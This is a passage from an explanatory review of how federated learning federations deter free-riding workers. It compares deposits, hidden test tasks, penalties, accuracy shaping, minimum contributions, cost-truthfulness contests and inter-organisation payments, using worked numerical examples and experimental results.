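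Auricchio and colleagues identify the rewards and checking probabilities that minimise the server's total cost while making it worthwhile for workers to join and train honestly. Every worker trains at the resulting equilibrium. In their experiments on several datasets, these settings minimised the cost, and training converged as fast as before.

This approach depends on the proof being reliable. The simplified calculation assumes that a check always catches a pretender and never accuses an honest worker. None of the statistical detectors are nearly that accurate. Even a perfect proof would verify only the training, not the labelling that came before it.

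### Hiding tests among real tasks

A federation can also test workers with tasks that look like real training. *FLET* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates these tests from reference data and mixes them with genuine training tasks without telling workers which are which. Because the server prepared the tests, it can judge the responses accurately, and a worker that fails pays a penalty. This prevents workers from doing only the tested part and skipping the rest, as they can when test examples are planted openly. However, the server needs suitable reference data, and the scheme fails if workers learn to recognise the tests.

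Guo and colleagues model this as a game in which only the server knows each task's type. The server also chooses what to reveal about a task's requirements, and may use this to mislead would-be free-riders. The solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about what it cannot see, and those beliefs fit what it has observed. Depending on the conditions, each player either settles on one action or chooses between actions at random.

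Like a tax inspector and a taxpayer, a server and its workers end up choosing at random because neither side can settle on one action. Suppose a worker saves $40 by pretending and pays a $200 penalty if the task is a test. The worker will do the work if more than a fifth of tasks are tests and pretend if fewer are. But tests cost the server money and do nothing for the model, so if every worker were honest, the server would prefer to stop testing, and workers would then start pretending.

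At equilibrium, the server in this example uses a fifth of its tasks as tests, and workers pretend just often enough for testing to break even. If a test costs $10 and catching a pretender is worth $200, workers pretend 5 per cent of the time, so free-riding becomes rare but does not disappear. The server could do better by committing in advance to a testing rate slightly above a fifth, since workers would then have no reason to pretend. A public rule in a smart contract might make this commitment credible, if workers could verify the rate without learning which tasks were tests.

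In their experiments, Guo and colleagues found that the scheme suppressed free-riding and left both the server and the participants better off.

### What privacy protection hides from the checker

The evidence that would expose a free-rider is often information that honest workers want to keep private. For example, the FRIDA checks estimate a worker's label mix, which for a hospital would show roughly how many of its patients have each disease.

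Some workers protect their data with differential privacy, adding calibrated noise to what they send. When honest workers did this in the FRIDA tests, the F1 scores of checks based on planted examples fell to 0.25 or less. The checks on the label mix held up better. The check for a made-up mix still scored at least 0.88 against two of the three forms of pretence, but at most 0.39 against noisy copies of past changes.

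Secure aggregation causes a more basic problem because it shows the server only the sum of the updates. If three workers change a weight by 2, 3 and 0, the server sees a total of 5, just as it would if they had changed it by 2, 2 and 1. It has no individual updates to compare or tables to match against them, and it cannot tell whose planted examples went unused. Lin and colleagues warned in 2019 that this would make detection difficult, and Recasens and colleagues say that their checks cannot work under secure aggregation without some additional mechanism. A hidden test task has the same problem if the server receives only the sum of the responses.

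A federation could let the server see totals for small groups of workers. A suspicious total would identify the group but not the member responsible, and smaller groups would reveal more about each member. According to Recasens and colleagues, group methods are usually less accurate than methods that examine individuals, while methods that compare encrypted updates can match ordinary ones but need an impractical amount of computing.

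They suggest using two servers instead, one that handles the workers' identities and another that examines the updates without knowing who sent them. This adds one transfer between the servers per round and no work for the workers, but it protects privacy only if the servers do not share what they know. Wu, Luo and colleagues found in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme With Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that existing two-server schemes can still leak private information when participants send malicious updates.

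*PVF-FD*, by Liu, Hua and colleagues, presents a free-rider detector for private federations whose members hold different information about the same people, such as a bank and a shop with the same customers. In these federations, a free-rider can submit worthless data summaries in return for a reward.

A detector that works on anonymous updates cannot enforce a deposit by itself, because the federation must know which worker sent a flagged update before it can take that worker's deposit. With two servers, the server that holds the identities must reveal who sent each flagged update, so every false alarm exposes an honest worker's update and puts its deposit at risk.

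## How large must a deposit be, and whom does it keep out?

A deposit has to be large enough to make pretending to work less profitable than working, but small enough that honest workers still want to join. The gap between these limits depends mostly on how well the federation can tell pretenders from honest workers. If its checks are poor, any deposit large enough to deter pretenders will also keep out honest workers.

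### The smallest deposit that deters pretenders

Suppose honest work costs a worker w. A worker that passes the federation's check gets its deposit D back and a reward R, and a worker that the check flags loses both. The check flags a pretender with probability p, the detection rate, and an honest worker with probability q, the false-alarm rate. On average,

honest work earns (1 − q)·R − q·D − w

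pretence earns (1 − p)·R − p·D

Both kinds of worker receive the shared model, so its value doesn't affect the choice between them. Honest work pays at least as well as pretence if

D ≥ w/(p − q) − R

If w = $30, R = $10 and q = 5 per cent, the deposit must be at least $45 when the check catches 60 per cent of pretenders. The minimum rises to $190 when the check catches 20 per cent, and to $365 when it catches 13 per cent. If the check flags honest workers as often as pretenders, no deposit is large enough.

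*OVIG* (2026) derives the same bound for a different arrangement, in which a model's owner hires someone to train it and a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training. It also adds a term for any private benefit a cheat gets if undetected. If a bank stood to gain an extra $20 by submitting a fake update without its rivals noticing, the minimum deposit at 60 per cent detection would rise from $45 to $59.

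OVIG assumes a false-alarm rate of only 0.5 per cent, which would reduce the $365 deposit in the example to $230. In tests, its check rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest training steps and caught every instance of four simple kinds of cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch of data. But the committee needs the training data to repeat the work, so hospitals that keep their scans private could not use this check.

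Even perfect detection requires some deposit. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies games with a known number of rounds, where everyone sees what everyone else does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's deposit must be at least as large as its gain from cheating in the last round, however long the game lasts. In the worked example, with perfect detection and no false alarms, the minimum deposit is $20, the $30 a pretender saves minus the $10 reward it loses.

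A pretender that is caught loses both its reward and its deposit, so the two have the same effect on it. A federation could therefore do without deposits and pay a reward of $55 at 60 per cent detection, or $200 at 20 per cent. *Pulsar Consensus* (2024), which describes a blockchain system, mentions reducing rewards as an alternative to forfeiture, because forfeiture might penalise people wrongly and discourage them from joining. But in a cross-silo federation, the members would have to fund the larger rewards themselves.

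### The largest deposit that honest workers accept

Let V be what the shared model is worth to a worker beyond what it would earn by training alone. Let r be the cost of locking up money until the federation returns it, as a share of the deposit. An honest worker gains from joining if

V + (1 − q)·R − w − q·D − r·D ≥ 0

which means that

D ≤ (V + (1 − q)·R − w)/(q + r)

With V = $40 and r = 1 per cent, the largest acceptable deposit is 19.5/0.06 = $325.

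| Pretenders caught | Smallest deposit that deters | Largest deposit that honest workers accept | Deposits that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $45 | $325 | $45 to $325 |
| 20% | $190 | $325 | $190 to $325 |
| 13% | $365 | $325 | none |

In this example, the two limits meet when the check catches about 14 per cent of pretenders. If it catches fewer, the federation has to improve its checks, pay more, or accept some pretenders. Honest workers do best with a deposit near the lower limit. They each gain about $17 on average with a $45 deposit, but only $8 with a $190 deposit.

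False alarms raise the minimum deposit a federation needs and lower the maximum that workers will accept. At the 9.7 per cent false-alarm rate in one of Nakamura's tests, workers in the example would accept a deposit of at most $178, but a federation that caught 20 per cent of pretenders would need at least $281.

A federation can widen the range of workable deposits by waiting for several flags before it takes one. Suppose the $30 of work and the $10 reward cover ten rounds, and each round's check catches 20 per cent of pretenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest workers. If the federation takes a deposit only after three flags, it catches 32 per cent of pretenders and punishes about 1 per cent of honest workers. The range widens from $190–$325 to $87–$925.

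This calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated from round to round, which would not be true for the eye clinic among general hospitals. Waiting for three flags also makes it fairly safe for a worker to pretend occasionally, since pretending in two rounds out of ten would raise its risk of losing the deposit only from about 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

### Workers short of cash

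The 1 per cent cost of locking up money is realistic for a hospital with idle savings. A hospital that must borrow its deposit and pay 12 per cent interest over the same period will accept a deposit of at most $115. It would join if the deposit were $45 but not if it were $190, although its work may be just as good.

The federation can reduce this cost by collecting the deposit later. In the scheme of Salizzoni and colleagues, workers pay in after each round and get everything back at the end, so later payments are locked up for less time. Suppose a worker values money 1 per cent less for each month it is delayed. Staking $100 in the first of ten monthly rounds costs the worker about $8.65, while staking $10 each month costs about $4.27.

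Salizzoni and colleagues also consider a rule that no player has to deposit more than it earned in that round. Under this rule, two or three rounds are enough to sustain cooperation in most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas they examined. In the early rounds, when little money is at stake, players cooperate partly because cheating would end the cooperation. If the designer wants a margin for mistakes, players must pay earlier, which costs them more. The researchers leave noisy monitoring and players with unequal amounts of cash to future work.

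Construction companies often avoid locking up cash by buying a performance bond, which is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay the client if the builder fails to finish the job. A hospital could offer a federation the same kind of guarantee instead of a deposit. This would not help anonymous workers, because the guarantor would want to know whom it was backing.

### Workers that avoid risk

The upper limit of $325 assumes that a worker cares only about its average gain. Smaller organisations may worry more about a large loss. Suppose a clinic would dislike losing half its reserves as much as it would like doubling them, and treats the model's value as money. With reserves of $400, it will accept a deposit of up to about $230. With reserves of $200, it will accept only about $170, so a deposit of $190 keeps it out even though it is honest and would gain $8 on average.

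Many small stakes are less risky than one large one. *TRUST* (2026) describes a system that pays auditors to check segments of a language model's reasoning. In its worked example, an honest auditor is wrong 30 per cent of the time. It earns 6 for each correct vote and has up to a 50 per cent chance of losing 8 for each wrong one. Even at the highest chance of forfeiture, it earns 3 per segment on average. Over a day of 1,440 segments, it would earn about 4,320, and luck would typically change that by only about 200.

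Federations can't rely as much on chance errors averaging out. A hospital might join one project a year, and if its data are unusual, it might fail many checks for the same reason. Splitting the deposit across rounds helps only with mistaken failures that are unrelated to one another.

*No Refund, No Problem* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people contributed to a shared fund that paid an extra return if it reached a target. Risk-averse people contributed less. Automatically refunding contributions when the fund missed its target raised average contributions only slightly, and refunds that people could choose afterwards performed relatively poorly. The experiment refunded contributions, not deposits, but its results suggest that a refund promise alone may not do much to reassure people.

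### Workers with the most data

Workers with the most data gain least from joining a federation because their own models are already good. In Bornstein and colleagues' cost model, a worker with m samples has an error cost of K/m when it trains alone and K/M when it joins a federation with M samples. If the worker already has its data, its gain from joining is V = K/m − K/M.

Suppose five hospitals hold a total of 1,000 scans, and K is 10,000. Each pays $30 to take part, and the other figures stay the same.

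| Scans held | Cost of errors alone | Gain from the shared model | Largest deposit accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $33 | $23 | $47 |
| 250 | $40 | $30 | $158 |
| 200 | $50 | $40 | $325 |
| 150 | $67 | $57 | $603 |
| 100 | $100 | $90 | $1,158 |

All five hospitals will join if the deposit is $45. If it is $190, the two largest refuse, leaving three hospitals with only 450 scans between them. The shared model gets worse, so the hospital with 200 scans gains only $28 and will accept a deposit of at most $121. It leaves, the hospital with 150 scans follows for the same reason, and the federation collapses.

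Moving part of the largest hospitals' deposits into their rewards works better than only reducing their deposits, which would keep them in but make it easier for them to pretend to contribute. At a 20 per cent detection rate, a hospital's deposit and reward must add up to $200. The hospital with 300 scans would stay if it staked $181 and received a $19 reward. The next largest needs a reward of about $12. The smaller hospitals could easily pay the extra $11, because the one with 100 scans alone gains $90.

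A penalty can also account for how much each worker is able to contribute. Under Bornstein and colleagues' penalty, each worker has its own target, and the server can set a different severity for each. A small hospital that contributes as much as it would have used on its own is not treated as a shirker.

### Smaller deductions for honest faults

Some honest workers break the rules because a computer crashes or a connection fails. Several designs take only part of the deposit for such faults. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) deducts 30 per cent of the stake for an invalid proof that the updates were added up correctly, 20 per cent for favouring certain contributors when unmasking the total, and 10 per cent for a failure that stops the round from finishing. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025)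 lets a participant keep some of its earnings after an occasional timeout but none after malicious behaviour.

If every false alarm in the worked example cost a worker a tenth of its deposit, the largest deposit it would accept would rise from $325 to $1,300. The federation can reduce the deduction only for faults it can recognise as honest. A missed deadline is easy to distinguish from a fake update, but an honest update that a detector wrongly flags looks just like a fake one. Graduated deductions therefore protect workers more against crashes than against detector errors.

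A small deduction for missing the deadline can also give pretenders a cheaper way to avoid work. With a $190 deposit, a worker that misses the deadline would lose $19 and its $10 reward, a total of $29, while doing the work costs $30. If the worker still receives the model, it does slightly better by missing the deadline on purpose. The federation has to withhold the model from workers that time out or set the deduction above $20, the difference between the cost of the work and the reward.

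Penalties can also vary with reputation. In *TRUST* (2025), an earlier version of the auditing system, the probability that an auditor loses money for a wrong vote depends on its record. The 2026 version keeps that probability between a lower and an upper limit. Its designers raised the lower limit from 20 to 35 per cent after finding that 20 per cent was too low to meet their own conditions.

The example also assumes that a malicious auditor is always wrong and so loses 4 per segment. A lazy auditor that flips a coin to choose "pass" or "fail" would be right half the time. Even at the highest penalty probability, it would earn 1 per segment, while an honest auditor would earn 3 minus the cost of its labour. Honest checking is therefore more profitable only if that labour costs less than 2 per segment.

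### One organisation under many names

Some organisations could register several times, and a deposit does not reliably prevent this. An organisation must put down a deposit for each extra name, but it gets the money back if that name passes the check. Suppose a bank does the $30 of work once and submits slightly altered copies of it under four other names. With a deposit of $45, each copy earns about $7 on average after false alarms and the cost of locking up the money. With a deposit of $190, each copy loses about $2. The larger deposit deters the copies only by raising these costs, which every participant bears.

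The danger is greater if larger deposits also bring more influence. *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (Yang, 2022) describes a system in which a committee of workers runs the federation and workers with larger deposits are more likely to be elected. An attacker could fund many accounts, win control of the committee, and then withdraw the deposits, so the attack would cost almost nothing. Yang therefore gives more weight to the accuracy of a worker's past models than to its deposit.

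*Flow* (2019), a blockchain design, counts stake in equal units, so it treats a holder of five units exactly like five holders of one. Splitting stake between accounts therefore brings no advantage, but a rich holder still has more influence than a poor one. Neither approach shows whether two accounts belong to different organisations. To show that, a federation needs something like the compulsory registration that Witt and colleagues suggest, which is practical for twenty hospitals with known addresses but much harder for anonymous workers.

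### Workers that collude

Collusion can lower the detection rate when workers judge one another. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes rules for markets of autonomous software agents, therefore adjusts its minimum stake for the chance that a coalition forms. For one type of check, it estimates a detection rate of 33 to 67 per cent before this adjustment. With the worked example's other figures, the deposit would have to be $97 at the lower rate and $38 at the higher. The detection rate rises if honest checkers have the majority, because several of them have a chance to spot the cheating.

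Suppose a pretender in a federation of ten banks has four accomplices, and three of the other nine banks, chosen at random, vote on whether its work is genuine. The accomplices always acquit, and they have a majority on about 40 per cent of such panels, so a detection rate of 60 per cent falls to about 36 per cent and the minimum deposit rises from $45 to $88. If the five colluding banks also vote to condemn honest ones, they control about 60 per cent of the panels that judge an honest bank. Honest banks then lose their deposits more often than pretenders do, so no deposit would help.

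Judges can also be required to put deposits at risk. *STAKESURE* (2024) describes a system that destroys the stake of validators, the participants who confirm a blockchain's records, if they can be proved to have broken the rules. If an attack needs validators holding a third of the total stake, a briber has to make it worthwhile for them to risk that amount. This protects a federation only if a dishonest vote can be proved, which is difficult when judges are voting on whether an unusual update is genuine.

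*FLAI Protocol* (2026) reports tests in which free-riders earned less than 1 per cent of rewards and ten colluding nodes gained at most 7 per cent. The system scores contributions inside secure hardware instead of having workers vote on one another. When one part of the score was removed, free-riders received 8 to 10 per cent of rewards.

### Who receives forfeited money

Destroying forfeited deposits means nobody profits from an accusation. But if ten honest banks each stake $190 and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, they lose a combined $95 per run on average.

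Sharing forfeited deposits among the other members returns this money to the group. If everyone is honest, each bank can expect to receive as much from others' false alarms as it loses from its own. The largest deposit that a worker will accept then rises from $325 to $1,950, provided it cares only about its average outcome. The smallest deposit that deters pretence stays the same, because honest workers and pretenders receive the same share of others' forfeits. However, the other nine banks receive $21 each whenever the federation finds a bank guilty, which gives them a reason to convict if they also judge the case.

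The reputation-based workflow instead gives forfeited deposits to whoever commissioned the training. That party would profit from falsely accusing an honest worker. Labour economists have raised the same objection to bonds that employees would forfeit to their employer for shirking.

Some systems pay whoever exposes a breach. In the system of Liang and colleagues, a worker that proves the coordinator published false rewards receives the coordinator's stake, and a worker that makes a false challenge pays a penalty. Their proof that honest checking pays counts the coordinator's stake as part of the checker's earnings even when the coordinator is honest. But an honest coordinator keeps its stake, so a worker that skips checking does at least as well in that case. The reward therefore encourages checking only if workers expect some cheating.

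Paying the whole deposit to the challenger would also let a pretender challenge itself under another name and get its money back. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) gives the challenger only part of the forfeited deposit. Even a partial payment weakens the deterrent if the pretender's second account makes the challenge first. If the challenger receives half, a pretender recovers $95 of a $190 deposit, so the federation would have to double the deposit to $380, which is more than the $325 that honest workers in the example will accept.

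*EigenAI* (2026) divides forfeited deposits between challengers and the verifiers who judge the dispute, and may destroy the rest or send it to a treasury. The verifiers gain from a conviction, but each must rerun the disputed computation and check that the output matches exactly, and two-thirds must agree. They can check for an exact match because the system makes an AI model give the same output each time it runs. Federated training on private data has no comparable test.

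*Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) describes a storage network that does not use voting to decide forfeiture. A storage provider loses its stake only on hard evidence, such as failing to prove during an inspection that it still holds a file. Its peers audit it, but the network pays them only when they report that it passed, so they earn nothing by accusing it. Because they might approve everything without looking, the network also inspects the auditors. A federation could likewise take deposits only for breaches it can prove, such as failing to reveal committed labels, and use doubtful detector scores only to reduce rewards.

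### Deposits in public-goods experiments

Economists studied deposits as a remedy for free-riding before designers of federated learning adopted them. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes collecting deposits in advance in situations such as climate treaties, where no authority can collect fines from those who break their promises.

In the first stage, every player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all pay, each player gets its deposit back only if it contributes its agreed share in the second stage. If any player refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and the players contribute whatever they like.

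Suppose ten players each agree to contribute $100, and every dollar contributed is worth 30 cents to each of them. If all contribute, each receives $300 and is $200 better off. A player that keeps its $100 still receives $270, so it gains $70 by free-riding. A deposit of just over $70 therefore makes contributing the best choice, whatever the others do. Refusing to pay the deposit is no better, because everyone then plays the ordinary game, in which nobody contributes.

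*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007, working-paper version) shows how a limited budget restricts this arrangement. In its example, a player with only $100 has to cover both its contribution and its deposit, so it could contribute at most $59 and deposit the other $41. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the project into stages and returning the deposit after each one. With ten stages, the same player could contribute about $93, because it would reuse one small deposit. A federation that trains in rounds could also reuse deposits this way.

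They also find that a small fee for running the institution creates a coordination problem. If players lose part of their deposit even when the agreement fails, nobody wants to be the only one to pay. It is then stable for everyone to pay, but also for nobody to pay. Blockchain transaction fees would have the same effect on a federation, though a contract could avoid this by letting members sign up before they send any money.

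Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in a laboratory. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, and if enough of them joined, those who complied got their money back. When the agreement required everyone to join, the group achieved nearly the greatest possible total benefit. When it required only some of them to join, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made matters worse.

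Similarly, in an earlier experiment by McEvoy (2008), making members of a coalition pay for enforcement reduced the total they provided, partly because many broke their commitments anyway. Requiring everyone to join before the coalition could form raised average provision significantly. In a federation, this rule gives each hospital a reason to join, since it can no longer refuse and still benefit from the others' work for free. But the rule also lets a single hospital that cannot afford the deposit stop the project. A federation that withholds its model from non-members has less need for the rule.

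Deposits may also work for reasons that the formula for the minimum deposit leaves out. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that agreements with deposits remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much the public good would benefit them. Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable helped. Cherry and McEvoy conclude that paying in advance helps people coordinate, perhaps because it shows each person that the others intend to contribute.

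A federation should be cautious about relying on this effect. An experimenter records every contribution and can return deposits without mistakes, but a hospital risks losing its deposit after doing honest work. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, treats imperfect monitoring as a separate problem for deposit schemes, along with partial participation and reputation.

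## Do other remedies work better than a fee or a deposit?

Some remedies avoid the cash problem that fees and deposits create, but almost all still depend on measuring what each worker contributes. Instead of charging for the model, a federation can give a worker that contributes little a poor model or none. In the ten-worker example, requiring a minimum contribution does as well as the best possible fee. Other schemes make workers collect far more data than they would for their own benefit, and most fail if a worker can exaggerate how much it did.

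### A model only as good as the contribution

Accuracy shaping gives each worker a model whose accuracy depends on how much the worker contributed. Karimireddy and colleagues designed it for companies that send data directly to a central server, such as carmakers that add driving records to a government repository. The server publishes its rule, the companies decide how much to contribute, and the server returns a model to each.

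The rule starts from the point at which a worker would stop collecting data on its own. In the ten-worker example, that is 100 samples, where errors cost 100. A worker needs no encouragement to get that far, so the server returns a model no better than the worker could train on its own data. Beyond 100, another sample costs the worker 1 but would reduce its own model's error cost by less than 1. The server therefore uses the other workers' data to reduce the returned model's error cost by slightly more than 1 for each extra sample, until it returns the full model.

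In the notation of the example, the returned model has an error cost of

K/m, if the worker supplies m* samples or fewer

K/m* − (c + ε)·(m − m*), if it supplies more than m* but has not yet earned the full model

K/M, once it has earned the full model

where ε is a small bonus that makes each extra sample worth the trouble. With ten identical workers and a negligible bonus, the middle line meets the full model when 200 − m = 10,000/(10·m), which gives about 195 samples each. The total is 1,949 samples and errors cost each worker only 5.

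Each worker's loss is then 5 + 195 = 200, the same as if it worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds for every worker, and that no rule could collect more data without driving workers away. The whole benefit of cooperation goes to the people who use the model, which is better as a result. Every worker receives the full model, because the threat of a worse one is enough to make them contribute.

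The incentive is weak, however. A worker's loss is about 200 whether it supplies 150 samples or 195, so only the bonus persuades it to supply 195. If the bonus is a tenth of the cost of a sample, each worker supplies 186 and its loss falls to 191. A hospital that also had to pay a lawyer to read the agreement would not join unless the server left it some gain. Karimireddy and colleagues say their framework can be extended to cover such joining costs.

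Accuracy shaping can also get workers to solve a problem that none of them would attempt alone. In the earlier example, where a model trained on M samples is worth 1,000 − 20,000/√M and each sample costs 0.64, ten workers would collect about 12,870 samples in total, and each would spend 824 on a model worth 824. Nobody collecting data is still an equilibrium, because a server with no data has nothing to offer, but the server can prevent this by promising to collect some data itself.

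### What the server has to know and control

To set each worker's starting point, the server must know what a sample costs that worker. This is plausible for carmakers, since anyone can estimate the cost of driving a mile, but not for a company with a secret method of collecting data. Karimireddy and colleagues analyze a version where the server knows that each worker's cost is either high or low, but not which. If the server gave high-cost workers the full model for a small contribution, low-cost workers would claim to have high costs. The server therefore has to give high-cost workers a worse model, even when they report their costs honestly.

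The server also has to withhold the full model from workers that have not earned it. That is easy when the server holds all the data and trains the model itself, but federated averaging sends the current model to every worker in every round. RealFM, which adapts accuracy shaping to federations whose workers keep their own data, degrades only the final model, by adding noise or by training it further on a skewed set of examples. A worker could therefore keep the model it received in the last round. *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang, Peng and Wong, 2024) treats the model as impossible to withhold because of these regular transmissions. Sending each worker a different version throughout would weaken the training, because averaging works best when all workers start from the same weights.

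Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023) designed RealFM, presented in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, partly because they doubted that equal gains in accuracy are always worth the same. In one of their formulas, a model's value is 1/(1 − accuracy)² − 1, so going from 48 to 49 per cent accuracy adds 0.15 and going from 98 to 99 per cent adds 7,500.

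RealFM also pays workers out of the server's own gain. Suppose the model is worth $10,000 to the server, which promises to share 40 per cent. Ten workers each supply 200 samples, but would have used only 100 if training alone. The rate is $4,000 divided by 2,000 samples, or $2 per sample. The server pays only for each worker's samples beyond the first 100, so each worker gets $200 and the server keeps $8,000, rather than the $6,000 it would keep if it paid for every sample. Workers do not learn the rate until training ends. The arrangement suits a company that recruits phones, but not a group of hospitals with a neutral coordinator.

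Bornstein and colleagues tested RealFM against a version of the earlier accuracy-shaping rule, using 16 simulated devices. RealFM increased the server's gain by up to five orders of magnitude and contributions by up to four. The payoff formula probably accounts for much of this, because it makes a model that is 99 per cent accurate worth a hundred times as much as one that is 90 per cent accurate. RealFM also requires each device to report its costs and how much it values accuracy to the server, and assumes that these reports are truthful.

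### A minimum contribution

A federation can avoid spoiling models by setting a minimum contribution and excluding workers that do not meet it. In the ten-worker example, suppose the minimum is 32 samples. A worker that meets it has a loss of 63, while one that refuses trains alone at a loss of 200. So every worker joins and supplies 32 samples, which is the joint optimum, without any payments.

The minimum could go as high as 195, where it collects as much data as accuracy shaping. Above 100, though, a worker will join only if others do. If the minimum is 150, a worker that joined alone would have a loss of 217, so nobody joining is also an equilibrium. Accuracy shaping avoids this problem because a worker always gets a model at least as good as its own data would produce.

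A minimum works less well when workers differ in how many samples they can collect. Suppose one of the ten can collect only 5. It cannot meet a minimum of 32, so it must train alone, with a loss of 2,005. Under the shared pot of fees, it could pay for the model and have a loss of about 63.5. Excluding it saves the others almost nothing, since the model is nearly free to copy.

Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning*, found that a minimum contribution can also make a federation unstable. In one of their examples, the minimum is 20 samples per round. The first worker values the model highly and wants a total of 45 samples. The second values it much less and will contribute 20 only if the first supplies at least 35. If the first supplies 45, the second joins, and the first can then cut back to 25. The second then leaves, and the first returns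 to 45. The researchers solve this by removing workers like the second until the remaining group is stable.

The example assumes that a worker outside the federation gets nothing, but a real organisation could train alone. By the researchers' formula, the second worker would get a payoff of 6.4 by training alone on about 3 samples, but only 0.7 by joining while the first supplied 45 samples. It would stay out until the first supplied about 227. Adding the option to train alone removes the instability, but the two workers then never cooperate.

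The same study simulated groups of 20 to 100 workers with different costs and needs. In groups of 100, an average of two to six workers contributed without a minimum, depending on the mix of workers, and 87 to 100 contributed with the best minimum for each group. In groups of 20, the minimum raised the average from 1–4 contributors to 15–20. In a comparison where a tenth of the workers valued the model highly, the minimum achieved about 92 per cent of the greatest possible total benefit. The arrangement with the greatest total benefit had the fewest contributors in the comparison, because it left the training to the workers best placed to do it.

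To find the best minimum, the server tries every value and calculates how the workers would respond, which took under a minute for 1,000 workers. The server relies on each worker to report its costs, how much data it holds, and how much it values the model. Huang and colleagues leave truthful reporting to future work, but suggest that a worker that overstates its need would have to do more work, while one that understates it too far might lose its place.

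### FACT: a penalty and a contest

FACT, short for Federated Agent Cost Truthfulness, uses money to bring each worker back to the amount of data it would use alone. Bornstein and colleagues begin with a penalty of

λ·(m* + g/(2λ) − m)²

where λ sets the severity and g is the part of a sample's cost that the worker does not recover through a better model. In the ten-worker example, g is 0.99 when everyone supplies 100 samples.

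Honest workers pay less under a harsher setting. If λ is ten times the middling severity used earlier, a worker that meets its target pays 4.5 instead of 45, while one that supplies 50 samples loses 251 instead of 169.

On its own, the penalty would reward a worker for overstating its cost, since quadrupling the stated cost halves the target. The contract fee removes that reward by taking whatever the worker still gains after the penalty. Together the two charges always come to K/m − K/M, the difference between the error cost of a model trained on the worker's own data and that of the shared model. The worker's loss becomes

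K/M + c·m + (K/m − K/M) = K/m + c·m

which is its loss when training alone. The severity and the reported cost have both cancelled out. FACT thus does with money what accuracy shaping does with the model: every worker gets the full model but pays for everything beyond what its own data would have produced.

The server returns the contract fees through a contest among three workers, in which the one with the middle reported cost wins. If a share F of the other workers report a lower cost, a worker's chance of winning is 2·F·(1 − F), which peaks at one half when F is one half. A worker that knows nothing about the others' costs has no reason to think its own is above or below the middle, so it does best to report its true cost.

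The proof depends on workers not knowing how their costs compare with others'. A hospital that knows it pays its radiologists less than most would do better to report a typical cost. If only a tenth of the others had lower costs, the hospital would win the prize 18 per cent of the time by reporting honestly and 50 per cent of the time by lying. With the prize of about 121 in the ten-worker example, it would earn an extra 39 on average by lying. The lie would not reduce the data the hospital supplies, because the reported cost no longer affects that choice. Bornstein and colleagues assume that workers do not collude and that the server is honest, and they leave collusion to future work.

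Lying about the amount of data is more serious. Suppose one of the ten workers does no training but claims to have trained on 1,000 samples. The server charges it less than 5, because a worker with 1,000 samples would gain little from the federation. The lying worker's loss is about 16, compared with 200 for an honest worker that does not win the contest. FACT therefore needs a reliable count of each worker's samples as much as the shared pot does.

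Bornstein and colleagues tested the scheme with 16 workers on two image collections, CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They set the costs so that a worker training alone would use 3,125 or 3,750 images. Compared with training alone, the scheme cut workers' average loss by a factor of up to three on the photographs and up to four on the digits. In another test, ten simulated hospitals trained a model to diagnose skin lesions, and the average loss fell by nearly 66 per cent. In every test, workers did best when they reported their true costs.

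These results provide little evidence about whether real workers would be truthful. The researchers simulated the contest by drawing rivals' costs from a bell curve centred on each worker's own true cost, which puts every worker in the middle. Each worker would then win about half the time, but only one in three can win a real contest, so the reported savings are probably too high as well.

### Rewards and prices set by an organiser

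An organiser that wants the model can announce a reward and let workers decide how much to contribute. Bornstein and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind by Zhan and others, in which the server uses machine learning to find the best total reward. If the organiser shares the reward in proportion to samples, it works like the shared pot without the fee. In the ten-worker example, a reward of 316 would bring the workers to the joint optimum. The organiser would pay all of it, so this remedy needs a sponsor. In their work on RealFM, Bornstein and colleagues add that it is hard to choose the reward before anyone knows how good the model will be.

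An organiser can also charge for the model in credits that workers earn by training. *OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to asynchronous federated learning, where the server accepts updates as they arrive instead of waiting for slow workers. Delays in these updates make it easier to take the model without contributing. Workers pay a fee for each download and earn credits for each verified update, based on how much the update improves the model and what it cost to produce. On three real datasets, the scheme produced at least 24 per cent more valid updates and at least 3 per cent higher accuracy than other recent methods. Workers need no cash to start with, but the server has to verify every update before paying for it.

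### Payments between organisations

When there is no sponsor, the organisations that gain most from the model can pay the others. Tang, Peng and Wong designed a scheme in which organisations agree on these payments through a smart contract, without a central coordinator and without revealing their costs. Each organisation decides how much computing power to use. More power allows more rounds of training before the deadline, but everyone has to wait for the slowest organisation.

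Each member organisation names the number of rounds it wants and a price per round. The federation trains for the average number of rounds requested. A member's payment per round is the price named by the next member in a fixed circle minus the price named by the one after that. No member can therefore influence its own rate, and the payments always add up to zero.

Suppose there are three banks, A, B and C. At the best number of rounds for the group, one more round would be worth $50 to A, $10 to B and $15 to C, and would cost them $20, $30 and $25. The total value equals the total cost, so the group should stop there. If the banks name prices of $10, $0 and $30, A pays $30 per round, B receives $20 and C receives $10. Each bank then breaks even on the last round, so none wants more rounds or fewer.

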